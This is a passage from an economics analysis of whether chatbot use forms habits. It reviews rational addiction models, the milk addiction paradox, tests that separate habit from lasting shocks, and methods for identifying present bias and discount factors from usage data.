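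The data also label conversations by scrambled internet address, not by person. A family sharing a connection can look like one user with varied wording, and someone who changes networks can look like a user who left. WildChat's users may also be unusual, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that as a group they resemble the most active Copilot users.

### New and long-standing users

Providers can also compare customers by how long they have used a chatbot. But length of use is the calendar date minus the start date, so someone who started in June 2025 has used the chatbot for nine months in March 2026. Because any two of these determine the third, no regression can estimate a separate steady trend for each, and analysts must make an assumption about at least one of these trends.

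*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise. The total text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers.

The timing of this growth suggests that a habit that builds with use does not explain it. Use accelerated in early 2026 among organisations that had joined at very different times. If each were following its own path after adoption, those that joined earlier should have accelerated earlier. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once, which could include improvements to the product. The figures also measure the text generated for whole organisations, which can grow because more employees log in or because answers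 get longer.

Anthropic (2026) compared individual users of Claude in a single week of February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task, and about 4 after further adjustment for the model, country and type of use. Personal conversations made up 38% of use among people who had signed up a year before and 44% among the newest users.

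Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who gave up are missing from the data. Their absence could explain the whole gap in success between new and experienced users. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 60%, and nobody improves. Newcomers then average 70%. If 90% of the more successful half and 30% of the less successful half still use Claude six months later, the remaining users average 75%. Adjusting for the task would not remove this gap if some people are better than others at the same tasks.

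Anthropic could check this by following everyone who signed up in a given month, keeping a record of those who left, and comparing each person's later success with their earlier success. It expects to separate these explanations better as it collects more data.

### A survey with two waves

Repeated surveys of the same people have the same problem as logs. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who interacted one standard deviation more intensively at the start interacted 0.43 standard deviations more intensively at the follow-up, after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and other aspects of their use. People who at first used the chatbot mainly for companionship also interacted more intensively later. The researchers describe these results as "reinforcing dynamics".

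Lasting differences between people, such as some being lonelier all year, could explain these results just as well. The researchers used Heckman's selection correction, but it adjusts for non-random dropout between the first and second surveys, not for these differences.

The long interval also makes habit a less likely explanation. In the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the after-effect of lower use shrank by more than a third every three weeks. At that rate, less than 0.1% of the effect would remain after a year. Habits formed with companion chatbots would have to fade far more slowly to account for much of the 0.43.

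The researchers recommend three or more waves, which would allow a rough test. If lasting differences between users explained all of the persistence, the figure linking the first year to the third would again be about 0.43. A habit that faded at a steady rate would give about 0.18 (0.43 × 0.43).

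## Why rational addiction models found addiction to milk, and whether the repair helps

A third survey wave would help rule out permanent differences between people. It would help less with influences that last a year or two and then fade, such as a long illness or a demanding job, because their effects on use shrink over time much as a habit's effects do. The rational addiction model appears to offer a stricter test. In its standard equation, derived earlier, past and future use should both have coefficients of zero if a good forms no habit.

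Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the equation to annual national data on milk, eggs and oranges in Canada. All three goods appeared to be rationally addictive. According to Cawley and Ruhm (2012), in *The Economics of Risky Health Behaviors*, milk even appeared more addictive than cigarettes in these estimates.

Some Canadians may well drink milk out of habit, since a person who pours it on cereal every morning will probably do so tomorrow. It is much harder to believe that people drink less milk this year because they expect to drink less next year, or that milk is more addictive than tobacco.

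### How lasting shocks pass for addiction

Suppose nobody has a milk habit, the price stays constant, and consumption varies only because of shocks that fade slowly, such as a baby boom or a health scare about fat. Let r be the share of a shock that survives from one year to the next. A regression of this year's consumption on last year's and next year's then gives both the same coefficient, r/(1 + r²). If r is 0.9, both coefficients are about 0.5.

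A baby boom raises milk consumption for several years in a row, so consumption last year and next year both help predict consumption this year. A researcher who trusts the standard equation would interpret the coefficient on last year's consumption as habit and the coefficient on next year's as foresight. The ratio of the two would imply a discount factor of exactly 1, close to what the theory predicts.

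Household data show the same symmetry. In *Rational Addiction to Soda by Obesity Status*, Reed, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied more than 9,000 American households that regularly bought low-fat or skim milk. In a simple regression, the coefficients for milk were 0.267 on past purchases and 0.268 on future ones. For regular soda, they were 0.142 and 0.139. In separate analyses of each household, 30.2% met the definition of rational addiction for milk and 21.4% for soda. A chatbot provider therefore couldn't avoid the problem just by having a separate record for each user.

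The usual remedy is to use prices in other years as instruments, but this is not reliable either. Auld and Grootendorst simulated data without addiction and found that this method was likely to produce false positives under any of four conditions.

One problem is high serial correlation, meaning that high years tend to follow high years. Prices usually follow this pattern too. If the correlation between one year's price and the next is 0.9, as in these simulations, this year's price accounts for 81% of the variation in last year's. Only the remaining 19% can help isolate the effect of past consumption. With so little independent variation, estimates become erratic and tend to move back toward the biased results of the simple regression.

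False positives also become likely when even a small part of the variation in prices responds to demand. If a lasting surge in demand raised last year's price, that price is correlated with a shock that is still raising consumption, so it is not a valid instrument. A chatbot company that tightens its message caps during a surge would cause the same problem.

Using more instruments than necessary also makes the estimates worse. With about 40 annual observations, each additional past or future price used as an instrument fits some of the shocks by chance. If there are as many instruments as observations, the method gives the same estimates as the simple regression.

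The last condition is that researchers impose common restrictions on the coefficients. For example, a researcher might assume a discount factor of 0.95 and force the coefficient on future use to be 0.95 times the coefficient on past use. Anything that makes past use look important, including a habit without foresight, will then make future use look important too.

Biørn (2009), in *Modelling Addiction in Life-Cycle Models*, objects more generally that very different models of behaviour can lead to equations with past and future consumption. Biørn also criticises the assumption of perfect foresight. The theory concerns how much people plan to use something next year, while the data contain only how much they later used it. For chatbots the two could differ a great deal, since someone making plans in March may not know about a model that comes out in April.

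### A test based on past prices

A little algebra shows both how lasting shocks imitate a habit and how researchers might detect the imitation. Suppose that a chatbot user has no habit and that weekly use depends only on the current price and a shock:

x(t) = a − b·p(t) + u(t)

u(t) = r·u(t−1) + e(t)

Here b is the effect of price, u is the lasting shock and e is the part of it that is new this week. Last week's shock must have been u(t−1) = x(t−1) − a + b·p(t−1). Substituting this into the equations gives

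x(t) = constant + r·x(t−1) − b·p(t) + r·b·p(t−1) + e(t)

Past use now appears on the right-hand side, as if it caused present use. But the coefficient on last week's price must equal minus the product of the other two coefficients.

Now take a user with a myopic habit and no lasting shocks, who follows the rule x = a + k·s − b·p. Replacing the unobserved habit stock s in the same way gives

x(t) = constant + ρ(1 + k)·x(t−1) − b·p(t) + ρ·b·p(t−1)

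The coefficient on last week's price is now smaller than the product of the other two by a factor of 1 + k. The table compares a habit that has the earlier example's values, ρ = 0.3 and k = 1, to shocks that keep 60% of their size from one week to the next.

| Explanation | Past use | Current price | Past price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shocks | 0.6 | −b | 0.6b |
| Myopic habit | 0.6 | −b | 0.3b |

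The difference arises because only the user with the habit keeps using the chatbot less after a one-week price rise ends.

Researchers can therefore estimate the three coefficients separately and test whether the one on past price equals the product of the other two, which econometricians call a common-factor restriction. If the data reject this restriction, lasting shocks of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation. The test needs prices that vary for reasons unrelated to demand. It is harder if a user has both a habit and lasting shocks, because past use is then correlated with the shocks that remain in the equation, and a simple regression gives biased estimates of all three coefficients.

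### Explosive paths and implausible discount rates

The standard equation has another weakness, which good instruments don't remove. Take the earlier example of a forward-looking user with θ = 0.4 and δ = 0.99, and let y(t) be the difference between their use in week t and their steady level. With a constant price, the equation is

y(t) = 0.4·y(t−1) + 0.396·y(t+1)

If y is multiplied by the same number m every week, then m must satisfy 0.396m² − m + 0.4 = 0, whose roots are about 0.50 and 2.03. With the smaller root, a user who is 8 conversations above the steady level one week is 4 above it the next week, then 2, then 1. With the larger root, any deviation roughly doubles every week and is more than a thousand times as large after ten weeks.

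An explosive path can satisfy the equation because the equation only links neighbouring weeks. Heavy use this week is worthwhile if even heavier use follows next week, which is worthwhile if still heavier use follows after that. No one would choose such a path as a whole, but it still satisfies the equation, and so does any mixture of it with the stable path. The equation therefore has infinitely many solutions, only one of which settles down. Changing θ or δ doesn't remove the explosive path, because the product of the two roots is always 1/δ, so at least one root is always above 1 in size.

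Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, suggested that the combination of a stable and an explosive root may explain the odd discount rates economists often obtain. Their simulations indicated that this combination can cause serious estimation problems.

Even a user on the stable path can produce a misleading discount rate. Suppose their steady level is 10 and they have 18, 14 and 12 conversations in three consecutive weeks. The true equation fits these numbers, with a constant of about 2. So does this one:

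x(t) = ⅓·x(t−1) + ⅔·x(t+1)

A third of last week's use (18) plus two thirds of next week's (12) equals this week's (14). The coefficient on future use is twice the coefficient on past use, and this ratio reflects only how fast use returns to its steady level. Read as a discount factor, it would mean that next week mattered twice as much to the user as this week. Both equations fit every week of the user's record as long as the price stays constant and there are no new shocks. Dragone and Raggi (2018) describe this ambiguity in *Testing Rational Addiction* and note that the coefficients in the alternative equation sum to 1.

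Absurd ratios do occur in real data. When Reed and colleagues used prices as instruments, the milk coefficients were 0.166 on past purchases and 0.258 on future ones. The ratio of the second to the first implies a discount factor of about 1.55, which would mean that households value future milk more than milk now.

Some of the trouble comes from the estimation method. Becker, Grossman and Murphy used fixed effects with price instruments to study cigarettes, and fixed effects estimates are biased in short records. Baltagi and Griffin (2001), in *The econometrics of rational addiction*, proposed methods without this bias and applied them to 46 US states from 1963 to 1992. Their results still supported rational addiction to cigarettes and were more plausible than the original results. Piccoli and Tiezzi also report meaningful discount factors, using another estimator on individual data and leaving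 the coefficients unrestricted.

A plausible discount factor is weak evidence for the theory, however, because lasting shocks alone can produce a value of 1 even when people don't plan ahead. The ratio of the two coefficients can also be implausible when people do plan ahead, so it is a poor check on the model.

### One lag and future prices

Dragone and Raggi's remedy is to estimate the stable path directly. On this path, future use follows from present use and from prices, so it can drop out of the equation. For the user in the example, this leaves

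x(t) = constant + 0.5·x(t−1) − 12.5·p(t) − 6.1·p(t+1) − 3.0·p(t+2) − …

One unit of price here is an increase that directly reduces use by ten conversations. Each later price has about half the effect of the one before it. The coefficient on past use still measures persistence, but the evidence for foresight now comes from how use responds to future prices. For a myopic user, all the coefficients on future prices would be zero.

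The approach assumes that people follow the stable path. Someone who knew when they would die would leave that path as the date approached, because a habit matters less when it has little future left to affect. Dragone and Raggi argue that people don't know when they will die, and show that the stable path is then the right one if the risk of death is constant. The assumption is less natural for a student who knows their chatbot access will end on graduation day.

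In *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2021) tested a version that includes only the previous, current and next period's prices. They first simulated static demand with lasting shocks, giving each of 2,000 hypothetical people 1,000 alternative histories of 500 periods. The average estimated response to the next price was close to zero, as it should have been, and the error in the coefficient on past consumption was below 1%. When they added up consumption across villages of 100 people, the estimated persistence was too high, but the estimated response to the next price remained close to zero. When they simulated people who did respond to future prices, the method detected the response.

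The method still worked when prices partly responded to demand, as long as some outside part of the price, such as a tax, could serve as an instrument. The estimates became less precise when this part made up less than a third of the price.

These simulations tested the method under favourable conditions, because the equation Dragone and Raggi estimated had the right form for the data they had generated. A history of 500 periods is also more than ten times as long as the Canadian record. They then reanalysed that record, and the results are below (standard errors in parentheses).

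| Good | Past consumption | Current price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes show a statistically significant response to next year's price, so only cigarettes count as rationally addictive. Dragone and Raggi conclude that the milk result was an artefact of the standard equation.

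The evidence that cigarette consumption responds to next year's price is stronger than the evidence that milk consumption does not. The milk coefficient on next year's price is about 1.7 times its standard error, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.62, so the data are compatible with no response or with one larger than that for cigarettes. In the simple version of the model, people should respond less to next year's price than to this year's, but the cigarette estimates show the opposite. Next year's price may be standing in for the prices of later years, which the equation leaves out.

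It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new equation, because Dragone and Raggi also switched to a method designed for data that drift over time. Consumption and prices of cigarettes, milk and eggs do drift, and Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that this may have distorted the 2004 estimates.

The size of the cigarette habit remains uncertain too. The Canadian estimates imply a long-run price elasticity of −0.59, while Dragone and Raggi obtained −2.61 for the United States with a one-lag equation. To calculate the long-run effect, researchers divide by 1 minus the coefficient on past consumption. With a coefficient of 0.879, they divide by 0.121, so an error of 0.05 in the coefficient changes the estimated long-run effect by roughly 30 to 70%.

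The repair had mixed results on household data. When Reed and colleagues applied the one-lag equation to all households together, neither milk nor soda appeared rationally addictive. But when they grouped households by average body mass index, a simple regression detected rational addiction to milk in the normal and overweight groups. Using instruments removed this result but produced coefficients on past purchases of 1.01 and 1.10, which would mean that purchases grow without limit. Reed and colleagues found these results so strange that they recommended rechecking their code.

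When each household was tested separately, 2.34% now appeared rationally addicted to milk and 1.01% to soda. Reed and colleagues compare these figures with the 0.25% that would pass two independent tests at the 5% level by chance. That benchmark is too low if many households have persistent purchases for any reason. Those households would pass the test on past purchases even without rational addiction, and 5% of them would pass the test on future prices by chance. The 2.34% is therefore not convincing evidence that anyone plans their milk consumption.

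Stockpiling makes the results harder to interpret, because a family that buys extra soda before a price rise is responding to a future price even if it has no soda habit. Dragone and Raggi accept a response to future prices in either direction as a sign of foresight, so a family that stockpiles but has steady tastes could count as rationally addicted. Cawley and Ruhm describe Gruber and Köszegi's finding that cigarette sales rose ahead of announced tax increases while smoking fell.

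Gordon and Sun deal with this in *Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction* by modelling stockpiled goods separately from the habit. Reed and colleagues report that, in this model, stockpiling alone best explained purchases of crackers and butter, while explaining cigarette purchases required both stockpiling and addiction. This result is more convincing than the one for milk in Canada because the model included stockpiling as a specific alternative to addiction.

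Chatbot users can't stockpile conversations, but they can do work early. A translator who expects a price rise next month might run several long documents through the chatbot this month. Her use would rise before the price did, and the one-lag equation could classify her as rationally addicted even though she had only done the work sooner.

### What the repaired test would find for chatbots

The one-lag equation is designed to distinguish foresighted addiction from any other kind of persistence. To tell whether chatbot use changes later demand, it is more important to distinguish myopic habit, which is an effect of past use, from persistence caused by lasting shocks.

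Dragone and Raggi did not need to separate myopic habit formation from static demand with lasting shocks, because both lead to an equation with past consumption and no future prices, which makes them interchangeable in a test of foresight. *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2020), an earlier version of their study, describes its simulated data without addiction as an example of myopic habit formation, although they generated the data from static demand with lasting shocks. They likewise conclude that Canadian milk consumption is consistent with a habit, but not with a forward-looking one.

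This matters because chatbot habits, if they exist, may be largely myopic. Allcott and colleagues found good evidence of habit in their social media experiment but very little evidence of foresight. A researcher with only the one-lag equation and a modest sample could easily have put Instagram in the same category as milk.

The coefficient on past price is more useful here than the coefficient on future price. Dragone and Raggi don't report it for the Canadian goods, but Reed and colleagues do for their households, which allows a rough version of the test described above. For milk in the full sample, the simple regression has coefficients of 0.357 on past purchases and −243 on the current price. If lasting shocks were the whole explanation, the coefficient on past price should be 0.357 × 243, or about 87, which matches the estimate of 87.

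Taken alone, this suggests that American households have no milk habit. But the standard error is 28, and even if the other two coefficients were exactly right, a habit with k = 1 would be compatible with the data. The results also differ by weight group. Lasting shocks would give a coefficient of 193 for households of normal weight and 166 for overweight households, but the estimates are 23 and −47. A habit that lasts only one period would give a value near zero, so these two groups appear to have one, while the obese group, with a prediction of 47 and an estimate of 49, does not. Body mass index is unlikely to explain this difference. Errors in the prices are a more likely cause, because Reed and colleagues had to infer what each household would have paid in periods when it bought no milk.

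A chatbot provider would know its prices and limits exactly, which would remove this source of error. But it would need them to vary. If a chatbot is free and unlimited throughout the record, the price terms disappear into the constant, and both explanations in the earlier table reduce to the same equation:

x(t) = constant + 0.6·x(t−1)

Neither one lag nor two can then separate them. Temporary changes in message caps could supply the missing variation, as long as the company did not time them to match demand.

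Researchers could also copy Auld and Grootendorst's idea of testing a method where the right answer is known. An unannounced outage next week can't affect how much people use a chatbot this week, so its estimated effect on this week's use should be zero. If it isn't, the outages probably coincide with changes in demand, and estimates of their effect on later use would be suspect too.

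## Can time inconsistency be identified from usage?

If users cut back before an announced price rise, their provider can infer that they look ahead, but not whether they would have approved of their own use in advance, because people with self-control problems can look ahead too. Becker and Murphy assume that users would have approved, since rationality in their model means having a consistent plan.

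Suppose two students, Ida and Clara, each have an essay to draft on Monday. As in the earlier example, drafting it without a chatbot takes 10 units of effort on Monday and brings 14 units of skill on Tuesday. Ida is present-biased, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. Clara is time-consistent but impatient, with a daily discount factor of 0.665. On Monday, both give Tuesday a weight of 0.665 (for Ida, 0.7 × 0.95). Both hand the essay to the chatbot because the skill is worth only 9.3 units to them on Monday, less than the 10 units of effort.

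On Sunday, their plans would have differed. Ida gives Monday a weight of 0.665 and Tuesday a weight of 0.632 (0.7 × 0.95²), so she values using the chatbot at 6.7 and writing the essay herself at 8.8, and plans to write it. Clara gives Monday the same weight but Tuesday a weight of 0.442 (0.665²), so she values using the chatbot at 6.7 and writing the essay herself at 6.2, and plans to use the chatbot.

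| | Plan on Sunday | Choice on Monday | Effect of a lock on Monday, valued on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Write it herself | Chatbot | Gain of 2.2 |
| Clara | Chatbot | Chatbot | Loss of 0.5 |

The usage log has the same entry for both students, but a university that locked the chatbot on Monday would help Ida carry out her plan and stop Clara from carrying out hers.

A researcher who knew the size of more distant consequences could use them to tell the students apart. If the skill arrived on Wednesday and was worth 18 units, Ida would write the essay on Monday (11.4 against 10) and Clara would not (8.0 against 10). But Clara would also write it if she valued the skill at 26 units, and a log doesn't record what the skill is worth to anyone. The researcher would have to assume how consequences change over time, for instance that harm is proportional to a habit stock that decays at a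 constant rate. The estimate of β would then depend partly on that assumption.

A habit also spreads the consequences of a conversation over many days, which makes it harder to tell a time-inconsistent person from a consistent one. With ρ = 0.3 and harm proportional to the stock, Ida gives the total future harm from one more conversation the same weight as a consistent person with a discount factor of 0.73 would.

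An implausibly low discount factor is weak evidence of time inconsistency. At 0.665 a day, Clara would care almost nothing about next month, so a researcher who obtained this estimate might suspect present bias instead. But inattention to habit or the explosive root in the standard equation can also produce a low estimate.

### Taxes that smokers knew were coming

Gruber and Köszegi faced this problem with cigarettes. They first had to establish that smokers look ahead, because they found the earlier evidence "very fragile". When they repeated the analysis of Becker, Grossman and Murphy with taxes in place of prices, the coefficient on next year's tax had the wrong sign over the original period. In a longer sample, the sign also became wrong when they allowed each state its own time trend. Smokers could also hardly have known next year's price, because legislatures enacted only 8 of the 160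 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect.

Gruber and Köszegi therefore looked at the months between the enactment of a tax increase and the date it took effect. They needed data on smoking instead of sales, because people stock up. Before California raised its tax from 10 to 35 cents in January 1989, monthly sales jumped from 6.7 packs per person to 8.7, then fell to about 6. They used birth certificates, which from 1989 recorded how much each mother smoked in most states. With roughly 4 million births a year, they could calculate mothers' average smoking for each state and month.

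Their estimate implies that announcing a tax increase that would raise the price by 10% reduced smoking by about 1.8% before the increase took effect. The estimate was 2.4 times its standard error, and allowing for state trends gave similar results. This is good evidence against complete myopia, at least among new mothers, who are not typical smokers.

Cutting back before a price rise is not evidence that a smoker is time-consistent. Gruber and Köszegi show that consistent smokers and sophisticated present-biased smokers both do this if the habit is strong enough. In principle, the two types respond differently to the length of notice, so comparing responses to price rises one and two months away could identify present bias (β) and the long-run discount factor (δ). Gruber and Köszegi's data were too imprecise for this, since even the combined estimate for all notice periods was barely statistically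 significant. A chatbot provider with millions of users could get more precise estimates by announcing the same price rise to randomly chosen groups one, two or three months ahead.

The policy implications differ greatly. In Becker and Murphy's model, the harm smokers do to themselves is no reason for a tax, because smokers already take it into account. Gruber and Köszegi estimate this harm at $30.45 per pack from shorter lives alone, about 100 times typical estimates of the harm to others. With a monthly β of 0.9, a smoker ignores a tenth of it, or about $3. The best tax is lower than that, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes less to restrain her future self. Their estimates of the best tax run from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on how persistent the habit is. They rule out the most persistent cases because smoking adjusted quickly after tax changes, and conclude that the tax, which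 then averaged 65 cents, should be at least about a dollar.

These calculations use people's long-run preferences as the standard, which in the example means using Ida's preferences on Sunday rather than on Monday. Gruber and Köszegi point out that people would use the same long-run preferences when voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow. For chatbots, knowing β would not be enough to set a tax, because the effect of use that corresponds to the $30.45 harm is unknown and could be zero or even a benefit.

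### A test based on price ratios

Pierani and Tiezzi (2017), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, explain that with present bias, the ratio of the future to the past coefficient in the standard rational addiction equation gives only the product of the present-bias parameter β and the discount factor δ. Chaloupka's estimate of 0.70 for American smokers could therefore come from time-consistent people with a discount factor of 0.70, or from people with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.74.

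Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, try to separate the two with the more general equation, which also includes last year's and next year's prices:

x(t) = constant + c₁·x(t−1) + c₂·x(t+1) − b₀·p(t) + b₁·p(t−1) + b₂·p(t+1)

In their derivation, the price ratio b₂/b₁ equals δ, and the use ratio is

c₂/c₁ = δ·(1 + βk)/(1 + k)

where k is the strength of reinforcement, as before. For consistent people β is 1, so the two ratios are equal. With β = 0.7 and k = 1, the use ratio would be 15% below the price ratio. Dividing the use ratio by the price ratio gives an upper limit for β, which comes close to β itself only if reinforcement is very strong.

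Piccoli and Tiezzi applied the test to a Russian household survey that followed people from 2006 to 2018. Their preferred estimates use 17,387 observations of 4,675 smokers aged 22 to 74, with cigarette prices from local shops.

| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's smoking | 0.407 | 0.043 |
| Next year's smoking | 0.399 | 0.046 |
| Last year's price | 0.0309 | 0.0156 |
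| Next year's price | 0.0306 | 0.0138 |

The use ratio is 0.98 and the price ratio is 0.99, so the upper limit for β is 0.99. Piccoli and Tiezzi did not reject the hypothesis that Russian smokers are time-consistent (p = 0.991).

This is weak evidence that they are. Both price coefficients are about twice their standard errors, so their ratio is very imprecise. If the errors in the four coefficients were unrelated, the upper limit would have a standard error of roughly 0.7, and even a true value of 0.5 would be compatible with the data. Researchers would need more than a hundred times as many observations to reliably detect the 15% gap in the example. The result also depends on the choice of method, since next year's price has no significant effect in any of the five other sets of estimates that Piccoli and Tiezzi report.

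The assumptions are restrictive too. Utility must be quadratic, and smokers must be either time-consistent or completely naive. Piccoli and Tiezzi leave out sophisticated smokers because their choices are the outcome of a game between present and future selves, which leads to a different equation. They also include only people who smoked in at least three consecutive years, which excludes many who succeeded in quitting.

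A more troubling problem is that the derivation treats a naive smoker's planned smoking as equal to what she later smokes. She plans to smoke less next year than she actually will, and the data contain only what she later smoked. If the equation uses her planned smoking instead, both ratios equal βδ, so comparing them gives no information about β. It is therefore unclear whether the test could detect the naive smokers it was designed to find.

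Pierani and Tiezzi's earlier test has a similar weakness. They used data on Italian households' tobacco spending to calculate the discount factor in two ways from price effects, and did not reject time consistency. But in their equation for present-biased smokers, both calculations give βδ, so the two results would agree whether or not smokers were time consistent.

### What choices alone reveal about discounting

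The difficulty also arises outside addiction. Economists have studied it in models where a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as opening a chatbot or leaving it closed.

Suppose someone opens the chatbot on 73% of evenings. In a common version of these models, this means opening it is worth 1 unit more on average than leaving it closed, counting both tonight's benefit and later consequences. If opening it makes tomorrow 2 units worse, tonight's benefit could be 1 with a discount factor of 0, 2 with a discount factor of 0.5, or 2.9 with a discount factor of 0.95. Recording more evenings would make the 73% estimate more precise, but all three combinations would still fit.

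*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) proves that, in general, any discount factor can fit the observed choices exactly if paired with the right immediate benefits, so a person who plans ahead can look the same as one who ignores the future. Researchers therefore often assume a discount factor, such as 0.95. They can instead assume a formula for the immediate benefits, which Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed can be enough to determine the discount factor, but the estimate then depends on the formula being right.

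A better source of information is an event that changes the future consequences of a choice without changing its immediate benefits. For example, a university might announce that students may not use chatbots in an exam three weeks from now. Tonight's homework is the same, but skill has become more valuable, so a student who cares about the future should do more of the homework herself. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) shows that one such event narrows the discount factor to a limited number of values, but not always to one. The predicted response need not rise steadily with the discount factor, so two values can imply the same response.

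Present bias adds a second unknown, β, to the discount factor δ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that, for sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, two such events usually narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs. In practice, researchers can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, because lowering either one has almost the same effect on behaviour. Abbring and colleagues recommend observing whether people are willing to restrict their own future choices.

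In theory, a known end date can help identify time inconsistency. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that changes in choices over time can identify both discounting parameters for a sophisticated person who faces a fixed horizon. A student whose chatbot licence ends at graduation could be an example. Tsubota's estimator worked well on simulated data, but real students may also change how they work as graduation approaches.

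Deadlines for single tasks are less useful for identifying time inconsistency. A student who finishes an essay with a chatbot the night before it is due may have a self-control problem, or may have been waiting for a free evening. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that a present-biased person becomes more likely to complete a task as the deadline approaches, but that any β and δ can explain such a pattern, given a suitable distribution of costs and benefits from day to day.

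Habits may make time preferences easier to identify in one respect. *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) shows that choices can identify these preferences if behaviour at least two periods ago still affects what people want or which options they have. A slowly decaying habit stock could meet this condition, and a weekly message cap could too, because it makes later access depend on earlier use. To identify present bias (β) as well as the discount factor (δ), however, researchers also need something like a delayed commitment, in which a choice today removes an option at a later date. Schiraldi and Levy argue that offering a commitment only once, as most field experiments do, is not enough.

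Researchers have estimated time inconsistency under narrower conditions. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* applies a model with several types of people to a programme that provided insecticide-treated mosquito nets in rural Orissa, India. Just over two thirds of the sample appeared to be time-inconsistent. The model can identify preferences exactly for time-consistent people and for sophisticated people, but only within a range for naive people.

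### Predictions, limits and choices made in advance

Ida and Clara behave differently on Sunday, so the most useful extra data come from before they choose. A researcher could ask both students what they expect to do on Monday. If Ida is naive, she will say that she'll write the essay and then fail to do so. If she is sophisticated, she will correctly predict that she'll use the chatbot, just as Clara does, so accurate predictions do not prove time consistency.

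Wrong predictions are more informative, especially when most errors go in the same direction. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey in which 56% of American high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later. Only 31% of this group had quit by then. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. Present bias could explain this, but so could not knowing how hard it is to quit.

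Demand for limits can reveal the sophisticated people whom predictions miss. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish aids that make it easier to go without a product from devices that only make using it worse. A consistent person who relies on a chatbot might want the first kind, such as a writing course, but not the second, such as a lock. One smoking experiment used a device of the second kind, a rule that participants tear up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Naive people don't want a lock either, so it helps to measure both predictions and demand for limits, as Allcott and colleagues did.

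The most direct test for time inconsistency compares choices made in advance with choices made at the time. On Sunday, participants could choose whether to have access to a chatbot on Monday, knowing that their choice might be binding. On Monday, the researcher would let a random half choose again. If people mostly switched from no access to access, this would suggest present bias, whereas ordinary changes of mind should go in both directions. People could also switch to access because Monday's task was harder than everyone had expected, so researchers would need to repeat the choice with different tasks and delays.

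The surveys by Kirk and colleagues, by Shi and colleagues and in *Beyond Benchmarks* all included questions about future choices. To test for time inconsistency, researchers would also need to know what the same people later did.

Providers' billing records contain some choices made in advance. Someone who pays for a month presumably expects to use the chatbot enough to justify the price. Someone who cancels and returns three days later may have tried and failed to quit, like the many smokers who relapse within a week, or may only have received an unexpected assignment. Limits that users set for themselves would be evidence of demand for limits, particularly if the provider also recorded how often users lifted them. Message caps are not such evidence, because the company imposes them.

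## Separating habit from learning, memory, lost skill and better products

Suppose a provider raises its message cap for a random share of users, then restores the old cap a month later. If these users still have more conversations than everyone else, their earlier use has increased their later use. The reason could be habit, but they may also have learned to write better prompts, or the chatbot may have more of their history to draw on.

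Some of these causes, such as learning that the chatbot gives better advice than expected, don't change preferences. The causes also differ in how long they last. If a school bans chatbots for a term, its pupils' habits will weaken, but most pupils will still know how to write a good prompt when the ban ends.

### Six rivals to the habit stock

In the rule x = a + k·s, a habit acts through the stock s. Several other processes that can look like habit raise a instead. People who learn to write good prompts get more out of each conversation. People who expected little may learn that the chatbot is good and so be more willing to open it again. Stored memory improves the answers without users having to explain their job or allergies again.

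Switching costs are the effort and lost data involved in moving to a rival. They tie people to one provider without making them want more conversations in total.

When people lose skill at working unaided, working without the chatbot becomes less attractive. Suppose a student always values a chatbot's draft at 8. She values writing her own at 9 in January but only 6 in June, because she is out of practice. In June she uses the chatbot, although its value to her has not changed.

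Better chatbot models can raise use over the same months in which a habit would build up, even though the improvement is not an effect of past use.

The table shows what each explanation predicts about total use of all chatbots by someone who has used one chatbot heavily for months.

| Explanation | After a month's pause | After a switch of provider | After a memory wipe | After a model upgrade | Test against a habit stock |
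|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit stock | Low at first, then climbs back | Unchanged if the habit is for any chatbot, low at first if it is for one product | Unchanged | Jumps, then climbs further | (baseline) |
| Learning to prompt | Old level at once | Small dip | Unchanged | May dip while people adjust | Teach prompting without adding use |
| Learning that the chatbot is good | Old level at once | Lower if the lesson concerned one product only | Unchanged | Rises once people notice the improvement | Compare a trial's effect on newcomers and experienced users |
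| Stored memory | Old level at once | Falls, then recovers | Falls, then recovers | Unchanged if the memory carries over | Switch memory off for a random group |
| Switching costs | Old level, same provider | Unchanged, and people stay with the new provider | Unchanged, but more people leave | Unchanged, and few people leave for a better rival | Make switching effortless |
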